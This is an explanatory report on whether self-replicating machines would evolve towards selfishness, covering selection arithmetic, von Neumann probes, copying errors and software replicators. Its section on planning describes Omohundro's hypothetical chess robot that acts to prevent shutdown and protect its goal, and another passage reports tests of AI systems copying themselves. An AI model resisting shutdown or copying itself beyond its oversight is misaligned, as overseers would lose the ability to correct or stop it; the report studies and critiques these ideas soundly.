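# Selfishness, self-replication and the evolutionary future of machine civilisations

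## The idea and the concepts it rests on

A self-replicating machine is a machine or program that can make a working copy of itself, which can then make copies too. Since the nineteenth century, several writers have asked what would happen if such machines became common. Some expect natural selection to act on machines as it has on plants and animals, and eventually to favour those that serve only their own spread. In the most far-reaching version of this idea, these machines leave Earth and fill the reachable universe, with little room for anyone else.

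The argument is a chain of five claims:

1. Machines copy themselves.
2. The copies differ, and they pass some of their differences on.
3. Some of those inherited differences affect how many copies a machine leaves, so certain types spread at the expense of the rest.
4. The types that spread best are selfish, meaning that their behaviour raises their own reproduction at a cost to others.
5. Selfish machines take the available matter, energy and computing power, including what humans need.

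"Selfish" is here a word about effects. It carries no claim about what a machine intends.

Any of the five claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. Machines might never manage to build copies without human factories. The copies might be so exact that all the machines are of one type, leaving no variation for selection to act on. Machines might differ only in ways that don't affect reproduction. The type that spreads best might also be helpful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can all fail at once because they share the same technology, and humans who prefer to restore the systems that have benefited them. Under those conditions selection can favour helping humans, although the advantage can vanish once the systems are able to restore themselves. Finally, selfish machines might do little harm if humans kept the power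 to stop them. Five such claims are less likely to all be true than they seem. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In June 1863, The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" in which the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery. Butler traced all machines back to the lever, much as a naturalist traces animals back to a common ancestor, and predicted that machines would succeed man as ruler of the earth. He argued that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He also saw that the analogy was incomplete, because machines would depend on people to reproduce until they had reproductive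 organs of their own. He thought people might well develop these, since it was in their interest.

Butler imagines machines without selfish motives such as avarice, jealousy or ambition. They treat humans kindly, roughly as humans treat horses and dogs, because they need the labour. The letter nevertheless ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of it.

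A century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec took up the point about reproduction in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described the coming world as "postbiological". He observed that human culture already exists partly outside human bodies, in libraries and computers, and that machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next with no humans involved. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and regarded the machines as humanity's progeny. In this report, a postbiological civilisation is one whose main actors are machines rather than living organisms.

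Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted in *Artificial Life* that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve from their original form. John von Neumann had shown in the late 1940s that a self-reproducing machine was possible in principle, and computer viruses were already copying themselves from one floppy disk to the next. Farmer and Belin compared these viruses with a list of the properties of living things and found that they had most of them. The main property they lacked was the ability to evolve, because random changes to a virus's code nearly always broke it, so new strains came from programmers.

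Farmer and Belin expected economic incentives to overcome this obstacle to artificial life, and evolution to be fast afterwards because it would be partly Lamarckian. Lamarck wrongly believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life, but a machine that can read and rewrite its own design could do so. It could also choose an improvement instead of waiting for one to arise by chance. Farmer and Belin were undecided about the outcome. They thought artificial organisms might compete with humans, and self-reproducing weapons, once in place, might be impossible to dismantle. Yet they also thought artificial life could be "the most beautiful creation of humanity".

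*Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) extends the question beyond Earth. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, defines a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He gives three premises for thinking that we live in one. First, intelligence elsewhere, if it exists, could be very old, because rocky planets formed early enough to allow it. Estimates of its maximum age run from 1.7 to 8 billion years. Second, technological civilisations last more than a century, and probably far longer. Third, over such spans cultural evolution, the change in what a society knows and can make, overtakes biological evolution. The third premise rests on what Dick calls the Intelligence Principle, that a society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or endanger itself by refraining.

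Dick concludes from this that a civilisation which survives more than a thousand years after entering the computer age has almost certainly become one of machines. If the biological phase lasts a thousand years and the whole history of intelligence a billion, only one civilisation in a million is still biological. Nobody has observed either duration, so the ratio is only as reliable as those two assumptions. Dick concedes that no accepted theory of cultural evolution exists and that he is extrapolating from current trends. He argues only that machines predominate and leaves their character open, allowing them a capacity for "great good or evil".

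The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the fullest recent defence of the step to selfishness in a 2023 paper. Boudry and Friederich dispute much of it in *The Selfish Machine?*, but they credit Hendrycks with replacing loose talk about the "evolution" of machines with a rigorous definition of natural selection.

### Natural selection, fitness and lineage

That definition comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds this combination at the core of summaries that go back to Darwin. The conditions don't require genes, cells or carbon, so a population of programs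 can meet them.

Natural selection also requires that the difference between the variants cause the difference in reproduction. Short lists like Lewontin's tend to leave this condition out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes it. If a flood destroys one of two data centres, the programs in the other will leave more copies whatever their merits. Biologists call this kind of chance change drift.

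A small example gives an idea of the force of selection. Take a population of 1,000 machines with room for no more. At the start 990 are of type A and 10 of type B, and every copy has the type of its parent. In each generation the machines build copies and wear out. Type B leaves on average 5 per cent more copies than type A, and when there are more copies than places, both types lose the same proportion. The ratio of B to A then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation, so that after *n* generations

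B/A = (10/990) × 1.05ⁿ

| Generation | Share of type B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

Little visibly changes for a long time. Type B passes the halfway mark in generation 95, and within another hundred generations type A has almost gone. Type A still copies itself as well as it did at the start, but it loses because places are limited. A smaller advantage mostly slows the process. With an advantage of 1 per cent, type B needs 462 generations to reach half. Ninety-five generations take about three months for a program that copies itself daily, and 9,500 years for a spacecraft that needs a century per generation.

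The table shows averages, but chance matters a good deal while a type is rare. If the number of copies per machine follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), the ten original type B machines leave no lasting descendants in somewhat more than a third of cases, despite their advantage. Once there are a few hundred of them, they are very unlikely to die out by chance.

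The 5 per cent in the example is a difference in fitness, which is the expected rate at which a type leaves descendants in a given environment. Because the rate is an expected one, two identical machines are equally fit even if a meteorite destroys one before it can copy itself. A design that copies itself faster than its rivals where electricity is cheap may be slower than them where electricity is scarce, and a change in who pays for the electricity can also reverse the ranking.

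A lineage is a machine together with all its descendants. A single machine may learn or wear out, but it does not evolve in this sense, so Farmer and Belin list the ability to evolve as a property of the lineage, not of the individual organism. The entities that grow or die out in the table are lineages.

Selection therefore doesn't require a wish to reproduce. Machines of type B don't have to want copies, know that they have any, or represent the future at all, and neither do bacteria. Lo and Zhao say the same of present AI systems, which replicate when companies deploy them and vary when companies train them. They argue that systems whose behaviour leads to more replication can become more common without anyone or anything intending it. *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* extends the point to techniques and ideas that people copy, which spread although they have no awareness.

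But the arithmetic also stays the same wherever the 5 per cent comes from. Type B may steal electricity from its neighbours, or it may be more pleasant to deal with, so that customers order more of it. Evidence that selection occurs is therefore not enough to show that the best spreaders are selfish. Boudry and Friederich make this point with domestic animals, which people have bred for docility. They add that Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, which a population can meet to varying degrees. Most computer viruses, for instance, reproduce at different rates but do not mutate, so they are only a marginal case.

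### Selection among many, planning by one

A machine could also come to guard its own existence for a reason unrelated to evolution. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He reasoned that because the robot can't play while it is off, it will rate being switched off very low and act to prevent it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owners unplug it, and there is a one in ten chance that they will. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it can rule out the unplugging by giving up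 20 wins, it can expect 980, so it will do so. By the same reasoning, the robot has grounds to seek more computing power and money, and to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if someone altered it to play checkers as well. The robot would do all this without being hostile to people, because its goal gives them no weight.

Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any end. They disagree about how much follows from it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent usually has several goals, and that survival can serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what humans want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who considered an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found no better than even odds that it would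 choose to promote its own survival, though he did find a bias towards keeping its desires and its options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of power does not determine how much of it an agent would pursue. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much unless the agent's final goals are known. In Tarsney's view, it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Omohundro's robot is therefore a reasonable warning about single-minded designs, but it does not reliably show what an arbitrary machine would do.

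Planning needs one capable agent with a goal and no generations, while selection needs a population, heredity and time, but works even on machines that plan nothing. Omohundro notes that evolution can act only against weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, whereas an agent that examines its own design can prepare for threats that have not yet arisen. Planning and selection also need different remedies. Building a machine with no interest in survival would deal with the chess robot's reasoning, but in a large population of copies, a rare error that restored that interest could still spread if it led to more copies. A ban on copying would prevent that, but would do nothing about a single capable planner.

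The argument about the evolutionary future of machines is mainly about selection among many systems, but planning matters too because one planner can found a population. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists copying as one way a system can protect itself, since losing one copy matters less when there are many in different places. He also expects such a system to store its data redundantly, check it for errors and resist changes to its goal. A planner of this kind would replicate but try to prevent variation, because a copy that differs from the original may not share its goal.

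## How machines could copy themselves and how fast they could spread

The argument begins with machines that copy themselves. In *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann set out a reason to doubt that any machine could do this, and pointed out that nature contradicts it. To build another machine, a machine seems to need a complete description of it, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder should then be more complicated than its product, and every generation simpler than the one before. But organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution complexity has even increased.

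### Von Neumann's design

His solution is a machine that floats in a reservoir full of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has four components:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates any description without carrying it out
- a controller, which starts the other two in turn
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

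The controller first starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. This new machine can't do anything yet because it has no description. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. Both of the now identical machines can repeat the process.

Von Neumann's design avoids an infinite regress because the machine's description leaves itself out. A blueprint that included itself would have to contain a smaller copy, which would contain a smaller one still, and so on forever. The machine instead uses its description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier treats it as data, duplicating it without interpreting it. The constructor also doesn't have to be more complicated than its product, since a more complicated product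 only needs a longer description. Von Neumann adapted this idea from Alan Turing, who had shown that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if given a description of it.

Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and biologists later found that cells also use genetic information in two ways, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match each component to a part of the cell. Ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, correspond to the constructor. The enzyme DNA polymerase corresponds to the copier, the molecules that switch genes on and off to the controller, and DNA to the description. The match is loose. Von Neumann suspected that a natural gene holds only general cues, not a full description of the organism.

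He also showed that the description can include an extra machine, which the constructor then builds along with each copy. A self-copying factory can therefore make other goods too, and a change to the extra part of the description passes to the next generation without stopping the copying. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, explains that he was interested in these inherited changes because he wanted to know what a machine needs in order to evolve. He thought self-copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it.

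Von Neumann also designed a version on a grid, with one part per square. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the machine's size as a box of 80 by 400 squares, with a tail of 150,000 squares to hold the description. Both versions prove that self-copying is logically possible. They prove little about the engineering, because the machine finds its raw material around it in a convenient form.

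### Making every part

A machine on an asteroid would have rock, metal and perhaps ice to build with. Material closure is the share of its own parts that a machine can make from the materials it finds. Ellery explains in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that for full closure, a factory must make all its components and all the tools that make them, and must have enough energy and control. Freitas and Merkle think this is possible because the factories of the United States together already make everything that goes into a factory. But people run those factories, which together are enormous, and it is difficult to get the same result from something small enough to launch.

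Freitas and Merkle summarise preliminary studies of manufacturing in space that put the attainable closure for particular products at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans need but can't make. The main ones are microchips, followed by items such as ball bearings and precision instruments.

Chips are light, but they are hard for a self-copying factory to make because the equipment that produces them is heavy. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine of several tons contains only a few ounces of chips, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. A factory that makes its own chips must also be able to make that machine, with all its optics and ultrapure materials. A 1980 NASA study found the same pattern throughout factory design. Adding a machine to fill one gap in the production line may open another, because the factory must also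 be able to build the new machine.

A factory with 96 per cent closure is therefore still far from independent. Suppose it weighs 100 tonnes and needs 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024 and require 4,092 tonnes of imports. That is far less than the mass of the new factories, but they could not keep multiplying without further shipments.

Very small machines might avoid the problem. Freitas and Merkle discuss a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a manipulator arm of about four million atoms, which nobody has built. If the arm placed a million atoms a second, it would assemble its own mass in four seconds.

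### A probe that builds probes

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at each destination and sends them on. Freitas's 1980 paper contains the first such design with worked-out masses and times. He adapted it from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light years away. A probe that copies itself also needs fuel to stop there. Daedalus would have weighed about 54,500 tonnes, while Freitas's probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes, 94 per cent of it fuel. It cruises at about 12 per cent of the speed of light and takes some 50 years to reach the star.

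On arrival, the probe lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a planet like Jupiter. For 500 years the seed mostly makes more of its own components. Its mass doubles about every 52 years, until it is a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe. Its robots dig up about 60 billion tonnes of ore in that time, while balloons collect fuel from the planet's atmosphere. A generation therefore takes about 1,000 years, plus the journey.

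Building a factory first saves time because the factory grows exponentially. Freitas calculates that the seed, working alone, would need 390,000 years to build a probe. If it instead grew into a factory for 1,000 years before starting on probes, the factory could build three every two years.

The probe carries its description in six memory stores, each holding about nine trillion bits, or roughly a terabyte. As in von Neumann's scheme, no store describes its own contents, and a computer copies the contents onto blank stores for the next probe. Electronics were again the bottleneck, because at the productivity Freitas assumed, either of the two kinds of robot needed to make the factory's computers would have weighed about 700 tonnes, more than the entire seed. He therefore had some robots copy their own kind for 267 years and then switch to electronics work. That assumes heavy machinery and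 chip-making machinery share most of their components, which is hard to believe of modern chip plants. Freitas offered the design to show that such a probe was plausible, not as a blueprint, and he assumed roughly tenfold improvements in several technologies.

Recent assessments disagree about how near such a machine is. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed one using current and near-term technology. Without its stored components, the probe would weigh less than 100 kilograms. It would print its mechanical parts from asteroid material, and they expected it to replicate about 70 per cent of its equipment. It would carry chips, solar cells and other electronics for its copies from Earth, so the number of copies would be fixed at launch. Its reliance on sunlight would confine it to the solar system. They concluded that full self-replication was not feasible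 with the AI and 3D printing of the time. AI has advanced a great deal since 2020, so manufacturing is now the more lasting obstacle.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, is much more optimistic. His group has 3D-printed electric motors, and he describes a way to print simple neural-network circuits from materials that asteroids should contain, so that a probe would not need conventional chips. He expects a probe to copy itself within a few years of landing. The motors are progress, since a factory needs many of them. But the printed circuits are still a plan, and most of the production line has yet to be demonstrated, so "imminent" seems too strong.

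### Copying software

A program needs no mine, furnace or chip plant of its own to copy itself, only hardware and access to it. In von Neumann's terms, the program is a description, and the computer it runs on already supplies the constructor and the copier. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) noted that AI systems and uploads (working software copies of particular human brains) could reproduce almost instantly. The new copies would be adult from the start. He thought a population of uploads might double in days or less.

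AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, according to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*. Such tests leave out much of what a copy would face elsewhere. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes simplified tests by the AI company Anthropic that omitted some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, a copy would also have to keep running after the computer's owner noticed it, and someone would have to keep paying for the electricity.

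Even a program that met no resistance would soon run out of computers. If it started on one machine and doubled every day, it would occupy about a billion machines after 30 days. Once it had filled the existing computers, it could spread only as fast as factories built new ones. Those factories depend on people, and their most important product, the chip, is the hardest part for a self-copying machine to make. Butler's observation that machines need humans to reproduce still holds for software as a whole, although a program can now make each copy without human help.

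### Crossing the galaxy

Thirty-seven doublings turn one machine into 137 billion, more than one for each of the roughly 100 billion stars in the galaxy. If machines doubled once every 1,000 years, about the generation time of Freitas's probe, those doublings would take 37,000 years. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so not even light could cross it in that time. Travel time therefore limits how quickly machines could spread across the galaxy, however fast they copy themselves.

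At a tenth of the speed of light, a non-stop crossing takes a million years. Self-copying probes have to stop on the way, and the stops slow the colonisation frontier, the outermost region that the machines have reached. If each hop covers a distance *h* at speed *v* and each stop lasts a time *T*, the frontier advances at

speed of frontier = *h* / (*h*/*v* + *T*)

The table gives the time to cross 100,000 light years at a tenth of light speed.

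| Length of each stop | Hops of 10 light years | Hops of 100 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.05 million years | 1.0 million years |
| 1,000 years | 11 million years | 2 million years |
| 10,000 years | 101 million years | 11 million years |

Ellery's estimate of about a million years corresponds to the top row, and Freitas's thousand-year generations to the middle one. Stops matter less for slow probes, which spend most of their time in flight. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) assumes a hundredth of light speed, hops of 100 light years and stops of 1,000 years. The frontier then moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years. The same paper cites an estimate of around 100 million years for probes that fly ten times faster but don't replicate, so replication can more than make up for flying ten times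 slower.

Other calculations give a similar range. Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites the physicist Frank Tipler's figure of 4 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes, depending on their speed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), also account for the motion of the stars, which carries settled systems around the galaxy even when no probe is in flight. With a launch every 100 years, crossing the galaxy never takes more than 300 million years in their model. Settling every system can take longer, but they find that ten billion years is enough if the number of settled systems doubles at least every 270 million years.

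No spacecraft has come near a tenth of light speed. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres per second, nearly 1,800 times slower, and would need almost two billion years to cover the same distance. That is still less than a fifth of the galaxy's age, which is why people cite the absence of visible probes in arguments about alien civilisations.

All these figures assume that enough probes arrive in working order. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, states that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe sends out two copies and then stops for good, more than half of the copies must arrive and reproduce for expansion to continue.

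### Why copying outruns resources

A frontier that expands at a constant speed *v* encloses a sphere of volume (4/3)π(*vt*)³ after a time *t*, so the resources within reach grow as the cube of time. Unrestrained copying is exponential, so the number of machines would eventually outgrow those resources.

Suppose the number of machines doubles every 100 years and the frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light. Ellery puts the density of stars near the Sun at about 0.004 per cubic light year.

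| Years | Stars within reach | Machines, if nothing limits them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,100 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 17,000 | 1,024 |
| 1,500 | 57,000 | 33,000 |
| 2,000 | 134,000 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 450,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 5,000 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million billion |

For the first 1,600 years there are more stars than machines, and a machine that runs short of material can move on. After that there are more machines than stars. Each star system can support many machines, and Freitas thought a single moon 100 kilometres across held enough material for about 40,000 of his probes. Even if every system had room for a billion machines, they would fill all the available room after about 5,100 years. Faster travel also makes little difference. At the speed of light the machines could reach a thousand times as many stars, but ten more doublings would use those up. In practice the resources grow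 even more slowly than the table suggests, because the galaxy is a thin disc and a large sphere soon extends beyond it.

Bostrom uses this arithmetic to argue that copying without limits would make the copies poor. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has risen for the past two centuries, which seemed to refute Thomas Malthus, the economist who predicted that population growth would keep workers poor. Bostrom argues that population growth stayed low enough for this because people don't want as many children as they could support and because human reproduction is slow. Copying removes the second limit at once. A welfare system that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, even in a fast-growing economy. Without such a system, income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to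 copy themselves. As with the thousand machines in the earlier example, one type could then spread only if another declined.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated in 1983 that replicating probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, number about 10⁴⁷ and then cannibalise each other. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that nothing restrains the copying. Even at one gram each, that many probes would outweigh the Milky Way many times over, so the doubling could not continue that far. Ellery rejects the scenario because designers could limit the number of generations. Such a limit would work only as long as every copy inherited it intact.

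## Whether copied machines would evolve

Natural selection and the loss of a built-in limit on generations both depend on copies that differ from the original. Accidental differences, which arise when a machine miscopies its description, are much easier to prevent than deliberate ones, which arise when someone redesigns the machine.

### Copying errors

Copying fidelity is the probability that a copy contains no heritable error. In a machine of von Neumann's type, only errors in the description are heritable. If the constructor bends one of the new machine's arms, that machine's offspring will still have straight arms, because constructors build from the description and don't copy the parent's arm.

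Suppose the copier gets each bit wrong with probability *u*, independently of the others. A description of *L* bits then comes through intact with probability

fidelity = (1 − *u*)ᴸ

If copying introduces one error per billion bits (*u* = 10⁻⁹) and the description is ten billion bits long (*L* = 10¹⁰), a little over a gigabyte, copies contain ten errors on average and only one in 22,000 is perfect. Each memory store in Freitas's probe holds about 900 times as much and would pick up about 9,000 errors.

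The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how many errors a population can bear. Suppose the best type leaves *s* times as many copies as any other, and a single error anywhere removes that advantage. The best type then lasts only if its perfect copies alone keep pace with the rest, so *s*(1 − *u*)ᴸ must be greater than 1. For small *u* this means

*L* < ln *s* / *u*

This limit is the error threshold. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) gives an example in which organisms that have two offspring each and miscopy one unit in a hundred can maintain a description of at most 69 units. With one error per billion bits and the same twofold advantage, the limit is 693 million bits, so the ten-billion-bit description is about fourteen times too long.

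Past the threshold, the best type disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, and some people have suggested it as a reason we see no alien probes. Error catastrophes can happen to programs as well as molecules. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) studies the same threshold in a population of Turing's idealised computers.

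The formula probably exaggerates the danger for real machines. According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), it holds only when one sequence is best and all the others are equally bad. Much of a probe's gigabyte of data could change without affecting how well the probe copies itself. A wrong digit in a star catalogue, for instance, might never matter.

Early life had a worse problem with copying errors. Without enzymes to correct them, genes had to stay short, but short genes could not hold the instructions for such enzymes. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls this a paradox. Machines don't face it, because their designers can include error correction from the first copy.

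### Refusing to evolve

A simple method is to store the description three times and take a majority vote on every bit. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three stored copies have an error in the same place, which has a probability of about 3*u*². With five copies, at least three must have an error in the same place.

| Stores | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Copies with any error |
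|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | nearly all |
| 3 | 3 in a billion billion | 1 in 33 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 in 10 million billion |

With three stores, about 4,000 of the 137 billion machines produced by 37 doublings would be faulty. With five, the chance of even one faulty machine among them would be roughly one in 70,000. Even then, a faulty machine would become a new competitor only if it still worked and the change helped it leave more copies.

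Designers could therefore largely prevent machines from evolving by making inherited copying errors so rare that selection would have almost no variation to act on. Lewontin's conditions don't rule this out. Organisms mutate at the rates they do because of their chemistry and history, and machines need not share either.

But the table assumes that errors in different stores are independent. A burst of radiation, a flaw in the copier or a fault in the voting circuit could corrupt every store in the same way. If that happened to one copy in a million, the expansion would include about 137,000 machines with such a fault, however many stores each one had. Probes would also have to vote regularly during the flight. If they voted only on arrival, when each bit had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, about 3 per cent of probes with three stores would end up with a damaged description.

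The most serious error would be in the instructions for the voting circuit itself. If a machine built its offspring without a working circuit, errors would become common again among its descendants. Most of them would probably fail, but they would also save the time and material used for checking, and a few might improve. Careful engineering can make all of these failures rarer, but it can't make them impossible.

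### Evolution inside computers

Experiments with self-copying programs show what can happen when copying errors do get through. Random changes nearly always break ordinary software, as they did with Farmer and Belin's computer viruses. The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, therefore designed a virtual computer, Tierra, with a language of only 32 instructions. Its programs locate code by matching short patterns instead of using exact numerical addresses, much as molecules in a cell find each other by shape. The virtual computer was also a precaution, because outside it the programs were only data and could not spread.

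Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. It could only copy itself. Its descendants shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and took turns on the processor. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes. Ray also introduced errors on purpose. During copying, one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which affected 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies. Other bits flipped at random in memory.

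The ancestor's descendants soon filled the available space with about 375 programs. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed, and a single flipped bit could produce one. The flip turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program then measured its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce next to a complete program, because Tierra let programs run, but not overwrite, each other's code.

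Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites then captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats later invaded those groups. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

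Nobody wrote Tierra's parasites, so they are good evidence that copying, errors and limited space can be enough for exploitation to evolve. They are weaker evidence about machines whose designers want no errors, since Ray supplied both the errors and a language that could tolerate them. But he also observed that once the population was complex enough, it went on evolving without random mutations, because parasites accidentally moved pieces of code from one program to another. Accurate copying would therefore not be enough to prevent evolution if other programs could rearrange the code.

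Tierra began with a working replicator, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began without one. The researchers filled a memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a very simple language that lets programs overwrite themselves and each other. In each round the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated the halves again. The experiment had no score or goal, but self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

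Mutation made little difference, since replicators took over in about 50 per cent of runs even with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings. Few of the replicators could have been present from the start, because only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent when the team planted a working replicator. In an emulation of a real processor, the Zilog Z80, better replicators repeatedly displaced earlier ones. But in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicators arose in billions of executions. The shortest replicator the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of the language, far longer than the first replicators in the other systems.

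Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. A follow-up from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, revises this. The team built a detector that recognises the first replicator directly, without waiting for replicators to take over. Interacting programs produced one after about 5 million programs on average. Completely random programs took 29 million, but random programs in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Randomly mutating existing programs a little at a time was also faster than interaction with the right mix of bytes, but far slower with an even mix.

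The replicators still needed interaction to spread, so the two studies agree on how replicators take over but not on how they originate. Neither suggests that a machine with a description of billions of bits would assemble itself by chance, since even 25 bytes proved too many in SUBLEQ. If people build the first self-replicating machines, chance need not explain how copying began, and the remaining question is how the copies come to differ.

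### Redesign and the Price equation

Error correction does not protect against deliberate changes. A company may replace a program with a better version, a probe may need a different design for a star system with little metal, and a rival may rewrite a machine's description for its own benefit. Once the new description is in all the stores, the voting circuit preserves it just as it did the old one.

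The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the effect of selection from the effect of such changes. For any trait *z*, such as speed or honesty, the change in the population's average over one generation is

change in average *z* = Cov(*f* / average *f*, *z*) + average of (*z* of offspring − *z* of parent)

Here *f* is fitness. The first term, a covariance, is positive when machines with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

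Suppose half the machines score 10 on some trait and leave one copy each, while the other half score 20 and leave three. The average score is 15. If the copies match their parents, the average rises to 17.5, because three quarters of the new machines come from high scorers. If redesign instead makes every copy score 4 points less than its parent, the average falls to 13.5, even though selection still favours high scores.

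When copying is perfect, the second term is zero. If the trait is fitness itself, average fitness then cannot fall, and it rises by the variance of fitness divided by its average. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In organisms the second term is usually negative, because most mutations are harmful. Deliberate redesign can make it large in either direction, so the theorem is then of little use.

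### Machines that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case as a tree. Each program designs successors with certain probabilities, the successors design their own, and no path leads back to an earlier design. Humans don't control what the programs propose, but they decide how much computing power goes to each program's descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness. This makes it a breeder scenario, in contrast to an ecosystem scenario, where the open environment determines which programs spread.

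A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its future here. Imagine that program A leaves three successors, but from then on its descendants only replace themselves. Program B merely replaces itself at first, but its descendants then double in number every generation. After ten generations A's lineage has 3 members and B's has 512. Harris measures this long-run performance with the lineage exponent,

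*g* = the limit of *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*) as *t* grows

where *Z*(*t*) is the size of the lineage after *t* generations. It is the average growth factor per generation, 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects the best prospects among its descendants. When two lineages have different exponents, the one with the higher exponent takes over.

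Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A single line of programs, each of which designs one slightly worse successor, satisfies all the assumptions while fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't reverse the fall because there are no competing programs. Harris admits that it seems strange for a capable AI to design inferior successors, but points out that a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards a later gain.

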